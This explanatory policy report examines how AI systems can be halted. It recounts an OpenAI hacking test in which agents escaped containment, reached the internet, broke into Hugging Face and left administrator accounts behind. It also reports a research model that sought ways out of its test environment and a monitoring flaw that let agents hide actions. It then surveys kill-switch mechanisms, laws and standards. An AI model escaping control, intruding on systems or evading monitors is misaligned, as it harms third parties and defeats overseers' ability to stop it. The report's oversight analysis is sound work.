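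OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without access to the open internet. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop. |
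| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of a shared server. OpenAI takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker. |
| 19 July | A new alert inside OpenAI starts another investigation. |
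| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and stops the tests. |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using the research models involved. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version. |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and, by OpenAI's account, stopped it, but its defences may not be the whole explanation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR with Redwood Research, found that the attack subsided after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Two groups of agents that had started at different times were cut off at the same time, and the investigators don't know why. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack.

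OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers partly by luck, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and a week after the attack ended. OpenAI's staff found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, then learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Until then, OpenAI did not know that it needed to stop the agents, though it was the only firm that could have halted every one at its source.

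Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some earlier warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June, monitoring raised an alert and someone with the right expertise reviewed it, but they judged that the test could continue. OpenAI says that the people leading its incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. Operators at DuPont's plant in La Porte made a similar mistake when they attributed a high-pressure alarm to a familiar fault.

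The events of 5 July show that a partial stop, such as cutting off one tool, does little to contain an agent that is still running and looking for a way out. OpenAI closed the route it knew about and restarted the tests two days later, and within another day agents had found a different route.

Halting the agents didn't undo what they had set up. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access with material the earlier agents had left behind. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by models. A stop requirement for agents therefore needs a clean-up rule, which emergency stops on factory machines usually don't need.

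Most of what is known about the alerts and decisions comes from OpenAI. Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at the company and read transcripts of the agents' work, but their remit did not cover OpenAI's investigation or response. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI also claims that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, which is plausible, but the incident didn't test this.

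### Pauses that developers imposed on themselves

After the break-in, OpenAI first paused the use of its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it carried out smaller runs and tests.

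The company also changed its default response to uncertain alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that staff must now pause an activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under the earlier practice, the June test continued unless someone decided to stop it. The new rule resembles the old British railway rule of treating silence as a danger signal. It will cause more needless halts, but pausing a test usually does less harm than stopping a train in a tunnel.

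In another case, OpenAI paused its own staff's access to a model designed to work on a problem for a long time. Earlier models gave up and returned to the user when they met a barrier, but OpenAI found that this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its test environment. The company later restored limited access with more monitoring. The model's persistence made it useful for long tasks but also harder to contain, much as Thornley's theorem about patient agents predicts.

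In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the second pause in three months. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, after 11 days.

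Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and the company fixed them. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood reported other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

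No incident prompted Anthropic's pause. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help build later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Smaller research projects continue during the postponement. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei would extend the postponement if he were not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

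These pauses count against the strongest version of the theory that competition makes voluntary restraint impossible. Two leading rivals slowed down within four months of each other, even though this put them at some disadvantage. But each company decided for itself how long to pause, what to exempt and whether it was safe to continue. The pauses were also short, and none took a public product offline. They don't show what a company would do if stopping meant losing its main source of income or its lead over a rival.

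### A stop for every job in the laboratory

OpenAI's most concrete response is a stop mechanism for its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central register of all the research jobs that use its models. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains how a stop works:

1. A researcher registers a job and receives an identifier for it. If the job involves agents, it also needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe.
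2. Whenever the job requests output from a model, it sends the identifier to the server that runs the model.
3. The server checks whether the job is still authorised.
4. If a researcher or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the server refuses the request.

The agent's program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model, so the stop doesn't depend on the agent complying. Output ends within 35 seconds of the decision, rather than immediately, because the system briefly stores earlier authorisations instead of checking each request afresh. Model output also stops if Control Room fails.

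In 35 seconds, 100 agents that each take 10 actions a minute would take about 580 actions. The same agents could have taken some 17 million if they had run without interruption from 8 July, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet, until 20 July, when the company stopped its tests. Control Room shortens the last step, but most of the delay in July came from earlier steps. Its register may matter more than its speed, because OpenAI needed nine days after stopping the tests to find the last version of the research model.

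Like any stop at the model's servers, OpenAI's doesn't affect commands already sent or copies held elsewhere. OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, how often staff use the stop, or how many of those uses were false alarms. An inspector would need all of this to judge whether the mechanism works.

### Stop options in agent products

Customers who buy an agent often know less about its stop mechanism than OpenAI's researchers now do. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey published in February 2026, found that several of the 30 agent products it covered can act on their own but have no documented way to be stopped. Some business platforms only let a customer halt all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

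A product may have a stop that its documentation doesn't mention, or a documented stop that doesn't work. The survey also describes products as they were months ago, and the market changes quickly. Still, a stop that a customer can't find is little use in an emergency, as happened with the escalator at Davis station. Requiring suppliers to document what their stop halts and what it leaves running would cost little, and a buyer could check the documentation in a drill.

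### When a robotaxi's halt does the harm

Driverless taxis have stopped in public more often than any other kind of AI agent, and some of those stops have gone badly. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres underneath it.

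Pulling over is normally safer, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which pulling over would have made sense. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision. The company then halted its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 of them to change how they behave after a collision.

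A stopped vehicle can also cause harm. In August 2023, San Francisco's fire department said that two stationary Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying an injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise disputed this, saying the ambulance had room to pass.

During a power cut in the same city on 20 December 2025, some robotaxis belonging to Waymo, another operator, blocked the road while they waited for replies from remote staff. The cars were programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that replies came late. Waymo suspended its service.

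It is sensible for a driverless car to ask a person for help when it is uncertain, but this fails if a thousand cars need help with the same situation at once. A similar failure would occur if a company's agents all paused for approval during an outage, halfway through payments or repairs. Tests of the stop mechanism should therefore include halting many agents at once and measuring how long staff take to bring each one to a safe state.

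## Laws and technical standards that require a stop

When Waymo's robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco, the company suspended its own service. If it had refused, California could have suspended its permits. Few other AI systems need a permit, so the power to stop them has to come from other laws.

Perez breaks any such power down into four questions:

- What is it possible to stop, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects?
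- Who may stop it, and over whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts when people start, check or contest a stop?

Anyone can stop an escalator's steps by pressing a button. Seeing a trapped person is reason enough, and no expertise is needed. In the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the only clear point was what could be stopped, since the company could cut off access to the models. Anthropic and the government disagreed about what evidence justified a halt and who should have the last word on the models' safety.

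### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez applied these questions to forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies written for AI. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, which he defines as a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the ability to halt.

| Instrument | What it can stop | Who may or must act | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
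|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | High-risk systems in use, and the supply of systems and models | Overseer, deployer, provider; authorities only over supply | Reason to suspect a risk or a breach | Mainly the provider's |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A running system or service | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The agency's |
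| Korea, Framework Act on AI (in force 2026) | A firm's provision of a system | Minister of Science and ICT | A breach found by investigation | The ministry's, using the firm's data |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | A running system and its supply | Developer, provider, state agency | A serious incident | The firms', checked by the agency |
| China, Generative AI Interim Measures (2023) | Illegal content, or the whole service | Provider, then regulator | Illegal content, or a serious or uncorrected breach | The provider's, then the regulator's |
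| China, Human-like Interactive AI Measures (2026) | The service | Provider, then regulator | A major security threat, or a serious or uncorrected breach | The provider's, then the regulator's |
| California, AI Transparency Act (2024) | One licensee's use of a system | Provider; public lawyers can sue | The licensee has disabled the labelling of AI content | The provider's |

Thirteen of the forty entries are laws on companion chatbots from twelve American states. All of them concern distressed users, and none requires the operator to end a conversation. Counting them as one entry would change the proportion to seven out of 28.

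Some of the seven also stop very little. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labelling, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Only the EU AI Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law cover systems in operation.

The survey leaves out laws that govern activities to which AI has merely been added, such as vehicle codes. Authorities have also used general laws to stop AI services. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The authority then listed the changes OpenAI had to make to restart the service, including an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The service returned about four weeks after the order.

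### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's stop requirement applies to high-risk systems. These are mostly systems for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, lending or policing, and safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Because the classification depends largely on intended use, an agent that writes software or organizes a company's files is usually not high-risk, even if it could delete a database.

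Article 14(4)(e) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe halt. The current text, on the European Commission's web page *Article 14*, qualifies this requirement in two ways. Overseers must have this ability only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider may build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", leave suitable measures to the deployer, or do both. A provider might therefore argue that it can put a shutdown procedure in the deployer's manual instead of building a stop into the system.

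Recital 73 is stricter, calling for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". This is the closest the Act comes to dealing with shutdown resistance. A cut-off or throttle outside the model's control would probably meet that description, but an instruction the model could ignore would not. Recitals are the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. They don't create duties themselves, but they help courts interpret the provisions that do.

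Article 26(5) of the Act also requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. Perez objects that the deployer itself decides whether this condition has been met. It has little evidence to judge by, because the provider writes the instructions and the deployer can't inspect the model. A bank that noticed strange rejections from its credit-scoring system would have to suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. Other banks could keep using the system unless someone else acted.

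The duty can also fall on a firm that can't carry it out. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, becomes its legal provider, even if the original developer still runs the model on its own servers. The original developer must give the new provider reasonable technical access, but mainly so that the new provider can prove that the system complies with the Act. The Act doesn't require the original developer to help with an emergency stop, so a careful buyer would require that help in the contract.

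### What European authorities can order

Public authorities can intervene in the supply of an AI system, but none may operate its built-in stop or order a running system into a safe state. If a system presents a risk, the national authority can order its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, and can ban it if the operator doesn't comply. The Act defines a recall to include disabling a system that customers already use, so an order can eventually affect a running system.

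The authority sets the deadline, which may be no longer than 15 working days. That is a reasonable time for recalling a household appliance, but in those three weeks, 100 agents that each take 10 actions a minute would complete about 30 million actions.

Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider of a general-purpose model, the kind that chatbots and agents run on, to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a request, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez found no other binding stop provision that applies to the model itself. The provision doesn't include a procedure for halting agents that are already running, and the Commission can't use it to retrieve copies of open weights.

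The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the Commission's AI Office supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include many agents sold by leading developers. The office can inspect the company's premises, demand access to the system, have the system withdrawn or recalled, and impose daily penalties if the company doesn't comply. Putting the model and the system under one authority makes a coordinated stop easier. But the procedure isn't designed for emergencies. When a national authority asks the office to act, the office has up to four months to announce whether it will.

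The same law postponed both the stop-button requirement and the deployer's duty to suspend. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies of the same type. A hiring system launched in November 2027 without a stop button could therefore remain on sale under the AI Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. AI providers update their products far more often than makers of medical devices do, so the exemption's effect depends on what counts as a significant change.

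### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has the most direct emergency power. The head of any central government agency can tell a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. This trigger is one of only two in Perez's survey that depend on the risk itself and not on the firm's own assessment.

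The law does much less to ensure that firms and agencies are able to carry out a shutdown. The science minister may only recommend that firms build in a shutdown function, so a firm could receive an order that it has no means of carrying out. Any agency can send the order, but none is required to prepare for sending one. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, provides for research into how to implement the shutdown. It also lets the minister order a firm to end a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

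Vietnam's Law on AI, in force since 1 March 2026, assigns duties more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, while deployers and users must record and report the incident. State agencies can require suspension, recall or reassessment without waiting for the company to fail first.

The Vietnamese authority can also order the suspension of a system that was already running when the law took effect if it finds a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. That power lasts only for the transition period, which ends in March 2027 for most systems and in September 2027 for those in healthcare, education and finance. After that, the authority can order a stop only if there has been a serious incident.

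China's rules mainly control information. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. The measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are closer to a safety rule. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it, and must keep the relevant records. Perez found no other instrument in force that specifies what to preserve when a service stops. Fines under these measures are capped at 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), so the threat of forced closure matters far more to a large company.

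Perez describes no case in which officials have used any of these Asian powers, although Korea's emergency shutdown power dates from 2020. How quickly a firm would obey is therefore guesswork.

### Why California's SB 53 isn't a shutdown law

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of advanced AI models to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. The law gives nobody the power to halt a model. Some vendors of compliance products wrongly claim that it mandates a shutdown capability, perhaps because they confuse it with SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that would have required a "full shutdown" capability. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024.

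A legislature could use SB 53's definition of an incident as the trigger for a stop. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same wording and shortens the normal reporting period to 72 hours. A state office that learned of such a model could pass on the warning, but neither law would let it order the developer to switch the model off.

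### Machines that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, specifies in more detail than the AI Act how a stop has to work. Most machines need an emergency stop that is available in every operating mode. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. The regulation treats the emergency stop as a back-up to other protective measures, not a substitute for them.

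Further rules apply to machines whose control systems keep learning. They must not act beyond their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time to keep them safe. An autonomous vehicle on a farm or in a warehouse must have a supervisory function that lets a person stop it remotely or send it to a safe position. An equivalent rule for a software agent would confine it to named accounts and databases and let its supervisor put unfinished work in order.

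The European Union has removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. The Commission must add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will then have one set of rules, and engineers who already know what a safe state means for a press or a robot arm can give the AI requirements a precise meaning. This change does not help with agents that exist only as software on a server.

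### Robotaxis and an official's two-minute order

Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, an emergency official can send a robotaxi operator an electronic message marking out an area. The operator then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. No AI-specific law gives officials this kind of power over AI agents.

This rule answers all four of Perez's questions. It covers the operator's cars in one area, an emergency official decides, the evidence is an emergency at the scene, and the official's knowledge is enough. It also accounts for the harm a halt can do, because a stopped car can block a fire engine. A comparable order for AI agents might require an operator to bar them from a particular payment network within two minutes, while their other work continued.

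Rules for automated vehicles also define a safe state, which engineers call the minimal risk condition. For a car, this is typically a stop where it doesn't endanger others. Even with a good definition, a car can cause harm if its software misjudges the situation, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman while pulling over.

### The Tesla recall of 2023

Regulators can also get a safeguard changed when no rule mentions it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled nearly all the cars it had sold in the United States, about two million, because of Autosteer, a part of its Autopilot system. Autosteer keeps a car in its lane but needs the driver to pay attention. After investigating crashes for more than two years, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that the car's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing the feature. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall.

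Tesla strengthened an interlock and a stop in cars that people already owned by sending out a software update, so no owner had to visit a garage. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched Autosteer on, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

US law requires manufacturers to remedy any defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, whatever the technology, so the regulator could act without first writing a standard for driver monitoring. The disadvantage is that the manufacturer designs the remedy. In April 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because there had been further crashes and drivers could easily reverse part of it.

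Such remedies are also hard to test. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, warns that manufacturers may fit automated vehicles too closely to known test scenarios. It recommends that authorities keep changing and randomising the scenarios and require operators to report incidents along with the distance their vehicles have covered. Without the distance, a regulator can't tell whether a drop in crashes came from safer driving or from people using the feature less.

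### Speed limits already in force

None of the seven instruments caps how fast an AI system may produce output or take actions. A Chinese technical document, the *Basic Safety Requirements* of 2024, comes closest, but its limit applies to users. A service must suspend a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day.

Two sectors have binding speed limits that cover AI but are not specific to it. One is automated trading, where the EU's caps and throttles apply whether or not the trading program uses AI.

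The other is driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which the EU and several other countries apply, covers cars that can drive themselves on motorways while the person behind the wheel does something else. It originally limited such systems to 60 km/h. Since 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but the minimum detection range it requires rises with speed, from 46 metres at 60 km/h to 150 metres at 130 km/h.

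The permitted speed thus depends on how early the system can notice a hazard, and the same principle would be sensible for agents. Suppose a rule allowed an operator's agents no more than 1,000 actions in total between the first sign of trouble and the halt. If an operator with 100 agents needed 10 minutes to detect a fault and stop them, each agent could take one action a minute. If better monitoring cut the delay to one minute, each could take ten actions a minute. Operators would have a commercial reason to improve their monitoring. The weak point is measuring the delay, because an operator's ability to recognise a new kind of fault is much harder to test than a camera's range.

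### How a technical standard becomes binding

The AI Act leaves its most important details, including what counts as a safe state, to technical standards. Committees of industry experts, researchers and officials write these standards, and following them is normally voluntary.

In the EU, the Commission can give a standard legal force. It asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standard and, if it accepts the result, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product built to the standard meets the corresponding part of the law. A firm may use another method, but it has to show that its method is good enough, so most firms follow the standard. The three stop categories for machines became part of European practice this way. A standard can also bind a firm through a contract, and a court may use it to judge whether a firm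 was careful.

Technical standards for AI stops are late. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) noted that standards for testing human oversight, including a "Trustworthiness Framework" from CEN and CENELEC, were still in development. In July 2026 the European Union cited the delay in preparing standards as one of the main reasons for postponing its rules on high-risk AI systems.

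Several documents that already exist deal with stops, but none obliges a firm to have one:

- ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, is about controllability. It covers how people observe an AI system's state and move it to another one, how control passes between the system and a person, and what that transfer costs. It is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard.
- ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, and firms can obtain a certificate for it. Only its guidance mentions plans for restoring an earlier version or turning features off. A firm could therefore hold the certificate and still have no working stop.
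- The *AI Risk Management Framework* of the US standards institute NIST calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use, and for named people responsible for them. It is voluntary.

An inspector could not use any of these to determine whether an agent had halted in a safe state. Perez found no instrument that specifies the order in which a stop should proceed. A useful standard would have to define a safe stop for each task. For an agent that books travel, it might require that every payment has a matching booking, that none of the agent's keys still work, and that the logs have been saved. An inspector could check each of these after a drill.

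### What companies have promised

Voluntary commitments mostly concern whether to develop or release a model. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Anthropic's policy provides for delaying development and deployment, depending partly on what its competitors do. Google DeepMind's policy provides for withholding a model if its remaining risk is unacceptable. Perez finds no provision in either policy for halting a model already in use.

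OpenAI's framework commits the company to halt development of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 the company reported that it couldn't rule out such capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. It paused the internal work that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued. This wasn't a clear breach of the framework, because the company had not established that Astra met the threshold. The wording leaves the company to judge both whether a model has met the threshold and how much work has to stop.

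Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* of 2022 is more practical. It requires the company's developers to describe how they would restore an earlier version or turn off a feature, and how long each change would take to reach every user. A regulator could ask any provider for the same figures. But this is an internal rule, and it assumes that features can already be turned off.

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It recommends internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee, but contains nothing about halting an AI system. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The outside auditors could still be useful if they tested stop mechanisms, but the accord doesn't specify whether they will. OpenAI's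 Control Room, which can cut off research agents within 35 seconds, already does more than the accord recommends, but OpenAI built it voluntarily and is free to remove it.

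## Bills for slowing or shutting down AI on government order

In June 2026 the US government had no law written for halting an AI model, so it used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent standard for using it. Several bills would set a standard, but they differ on whether the company or the government decides to stop a model, and on what must happen before a stop.

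### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and halting every copy and modified version under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to describe in advance when it would do this, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

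Under the bill, the developer would have controlled the kill switch, and no official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The state's attorney general could, however, have asked a court for an injunction against a developer that broke the law. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* nevertheless calls the bill the most direct attempt to legislate a kill switch that a government could use.

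Early versions of the bill seemed to require developers to shut down copies of their models on other people's computers, and open-weight developers had objected that they couldn't. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might later delete. The bill's author had already limited the duty to copies the developer controlled, which addressed Li's objection but left downloaded copies running. Open-weight developers also opposed a separate duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse, because they can't control what others do with a published model.

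Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 he ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch for advanced systems.

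### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a draft dated 13 July, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security power over systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. A company has to meet three conditions before the bill applies to it:

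- It operates such a system, or a product that contains one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The amount of computing needed to reach the threshold depends on prices. For example, 60 million chip-hours would cost $150 million at $2.50 an hour, which is over the threshold, but only $75 million at $1.25, which is under it. The draft uses the "prevailing" price but doesn't specify whether that is the price during development or the price today. The Secretary must update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the agency could settle this, and could also widen or narrow the bill's reach.

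Within the same 90 days, the Secretary must require these companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The draft doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping its inference. The agency's standards for carrying out a shutdown would be voluntary and wouldn't be due until 180 days after enactment, three months after the deadline for the requirements. The draft doesn't require companies to test these controls before an emergency.

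The bill is weaker on throttling. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), a release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says companies would have to maintain the ability to throttle their systems. The draft only requires the Secretary to consider making them do so, as part of a graduated set of measures that also includes disabling one capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary could then require none of these measures. Large providers already limit how many requests each customer can make, so they could probably obey an order to slow down. The list doesn't include a cap on how many actions an agent may take per minute.

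### When the government could order a stop

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
3. Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
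4. Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the third requires harm. That allows an early response to shutdown resistance, but it makes the fourth very broad. An agent that misreads a request and reorganises the wrong folder is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The draft gives more serious examples, such as a system that obtains its own weights without permission.

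The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and could order only action proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The agency would check compliance through an audit, the telemetry or an inspection, and report to Congress.

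A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a failure to respond would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. The draft sets no expiration date for orders and doesn't require a list of corrections like the one that let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again.

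Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A $20 million fine is nearly 15 days' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but about 15% of one day's revenue for a company that earns $50 billion. The largest companies might therefore find it cheaper to pay the fines for a few days than to stop, although the government could also ask a court to force them to comply.

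Another clause weakens the fines. A violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is sensible for a late report or a faulty log, but a company whose stop mechanism failed during an emergency could call the failure a technical defect, repair it within 30 days and argue that it owed no fine.

### Testing the text on real cases

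A company that uses its models only internally would fall outside the bill, because it doesn't offer them to anyone else. The bill is less clear about a company that sells one model and keeps a more powerful one for its own research. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. But a company that qualifies because of its commercial model must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the bill defines covered technology only by a computing threshold, so this requirement could include the internal model. Since developers often run their most capable systems internally before release, Congress should clarify whether the requirement applies to them.

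The revenue condition creates a similar problem for new products. A model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so if the $500 million has to come from that particular system, the bill wouldn't apply to its developer because of that model until 2027 at the earliest. Counting a company's revenue from all its large models would solve this for established firms, but not for a new company with a powerful first model.

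The bill probably also wouldn't cover a developer that only publishes open weights. A download isn't clearly a hosted service or a "similar mechanism", and few developers earn $500 million from a model they give away. A cloud company that earned that much from running the model for customers could be covered instead. The bill is harder to apply to a developer that both sells access to a model and publishes its weights. SB 1047 limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, but the new bill doesn't. Read literally, it would require the developer to stop copies it can't reach, which would in effect forbid publication. The Secretary must consider how weights are released when updating the definitions, and could restore the limit.

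The sponsors most prominently cite the July break-in at Hugging Face, but the draft might not cover it because it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the incident occurred during an internal evaluation that prompted models to pursue advanced hacking. One of the models was also unreleased.

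The government could reply that the test was over once the agents reached another company's servers. The draft's definition of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, supports this argument because the definition requires a controlled environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which doesn't require one. A company's lawyers could argue either that the agents were still in a test or that they were pursuing the goal the testers had given them, though in an unauthorised place.

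The dates may explain the mismatch. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, the day of the draft, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The drafters couldn't have had the incident in mind, and the version introduced two days later kept the exclusion. A simple fix would be to exclude tests only while their effects stay inside the test environment.

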